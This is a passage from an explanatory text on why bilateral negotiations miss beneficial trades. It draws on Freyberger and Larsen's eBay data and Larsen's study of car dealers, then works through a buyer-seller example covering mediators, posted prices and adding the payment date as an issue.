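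Freyberger and Larsen compared negotiations that began with the same posted price. Suppose two sellers each ask $300. One buyer offers $200 and gets a deal, while another offers $290 and doesn't. They assume that a buyer who offers more values the product at least as much, and that the possible surplus is at least as large. If so, the second pair missed a beneficial trade.

Under these assumptions, at least 37 percent of beneficial trades failed for the median product. Across products, this lower bound ranged from 18 to 54 percent. A separate measure is the share of failed negotiations in which both parties could have gained. The table gives both measures for the most popular phone in the eBay data and for Larsen's cars. Some of the values were calculated from the published figures.

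| | Cars sold by dealers | Phone on eBay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiations that ended in a sale | 65% | 28% |
| Negotiations in which both could gain | 82–87% | at least 51% |
| Beneficial trades that failed | 21–26% | at least 46% |
| Failures in which both could have gained | 49–64% | at least 32% |

The eBay minimum of 37 percent rests on an assumption that the data neither contradict nor prove, in strength between two others. Under the weaker one, that a higher offer only makes a large surplus more likely, the estimates are consistent with no missed trades for the phone. The data contradict the stronger one, that sellers who post higher prices always value the product more, for all 36 products.

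The estimate also changed as the researchers revised the paper. The median was 43 percent in Larsen and Freyberger (2021), 35 percent in Freyberger and Larsen (2023), and 37 percent in the *Econometrica* version.

Some sellers had set hidden limits at which eBay would accept or decline offers automatically. Freyberger and Larsen didn't use these limits in their estimates, but found them consistent with the estimated range of seller values. The minimum for missed trades was lower in negotiations where sellers had set limits, at 30 percent compared with 36. Fixed limits may help, or sellers who are readier to agree may be more likely to set them. The minimum was higher for experienced buyers than for inexperienced ones, so practice alone may not reduce the losses.

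### Why a particular deal failed

If Ana's negotiation with Ben fails, she can't observe the surplus they missed, but she may be able to tell what went wrong.

Ana and Ben may have had nothing to gain from trading. This is likely if Ben turned down packages that differed widely in price, date and quantity, or if Ana can verify that he has an alternative she can't match. Between 36 and 51 percent of the failed negotiations over dealers' cars had no gains from trade. In that case, learning more about Ben's preferences won't create a trade, so Ana should look for another counterpart.

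Ana and Ben may have missed a trade because neither knew what the other wanted. Ana can't rule this out if they argued only about price and never discussed the payment date. Another sign is that Ben refuses an offer but accepts a very similar one once she explains it. If she has no evidence about which issue matters most to him, she doesn't know enough to conclude that no deal was possible.

If Ana and Ben are instead concealing their preferences, they agree on what to exchange but get stuck on how to divide the gain. Each calls an offer final and then improves it, or they suddenly agree just before a deadline. Ben may say he can wait for years because appearing patient would get him a better price. If he later sells to someone else for less than Ana offered, he was probably holding out for more, although he may have needed money more urgently by then.

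A mediator can test for concealment by asking Ana and Ben for their limits in confidence and telling them only whether the limits overlap. The result is reliable only if the stated limits won't affect the price. If Ana and Ben expect to trade at the midpoint of those limits, they have the same reasons to exaggerate as in the sealed-offer game.

### Learning more or changing the procedure

Suppose again that Ana thinks Ben's discount factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.90. His later units are then worth between 1.08 and 3.65 to him, and 4.29 to her. Both can gain from trading whatever his factor is, so the theorem doesn't apply. The table shows the average outcome if she makes a final offer and he accepts any price that benefits him.

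| | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Surplus lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana offers 2.50, her most profitable price | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Ana knows his factor and offers just enough | 2.09 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Ana offers 3.65 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 0 |

Knowing Ben's factor exactly would gain Ana up to 0.94 units, but only 0.44 of that comes from trades they would otherwise miss. The rest would come from Ben, so he has good reason to keep his factor private. A price of 3.65 also secures every trade, without Ana learning anything more about him. If they traded often and wanted to waste as little as possible, they could agree on a fixed price near 3.65 and decide separately how to share the gain.

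Ana's time is usually better spent learning Ben's priorities than learning the lowest price he would accept. If she knows he cares most about early payment, she can propose a deal that is better for both of them. Knowing his lowest price mostly helps her pay less. She should still spend less on finding out than she expects to gain, and very little if she doubts a trade is possible.

A posted price helps when the parties know what they are exchanging but lose deals by haggling. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because each can only accept or refuse the price. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible surplus if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In Larsen's market, letting the seller name a single final price would achieve almost as much surplus as the best possible procedure,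 but the buyer's average gain would fall from more than $800 to between $474 and $649.

Finding more buyers can also help. Larsen estimated that the loss would rise to between 39 and 45 percent of the possible surplus if sellers bargained with a random buyer instead of the highest bidder. Ana should check whether several people have later payments to sell before she spends weeks studying Ben, since the most impatient of them will probably accept a price that suits her.

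A mediator can pass on information about priorities that the parties don't want to reveal directly, but the theorem still applies unless there is outside money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that two parties may be able to trade efficiently on their own if they are risk-averse enough, or if changes in wealth affect their choices enough. The paper also reviews a result in which a third party who knows neither value makes up the difference when the payments don't balance. This can work when the parties expect large gains.

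Adding an issue to the negotiation, such as the payment date, can remove the problem. Suppose Ana plans to pay for Ben's van in a year. The lowest price he would accept is between $7,000 and $9,000, and the highest she would pay is between $8,000 and $10,000. Because these ranges overlap, no procedure can secure every beneficial trade. If she pays today instead, he will accept $1,500 less, while her limit falls by only $500. His limit is then between $5,500 and $7,500 and hers is between $7,500 and $9,500, so a price of $7,500 is acceptable to both whatever their limits are.

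This works because both know roughly what early payment is worth. Adding an issue on which preferences are also private can make the negotiation harder to analyse. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) models bargaining over two assets and describes each party with three private numbers instead of one. Ana should therefore start with issues whose value she can check, such as the payment date if she knows what Ben pays to borrow.
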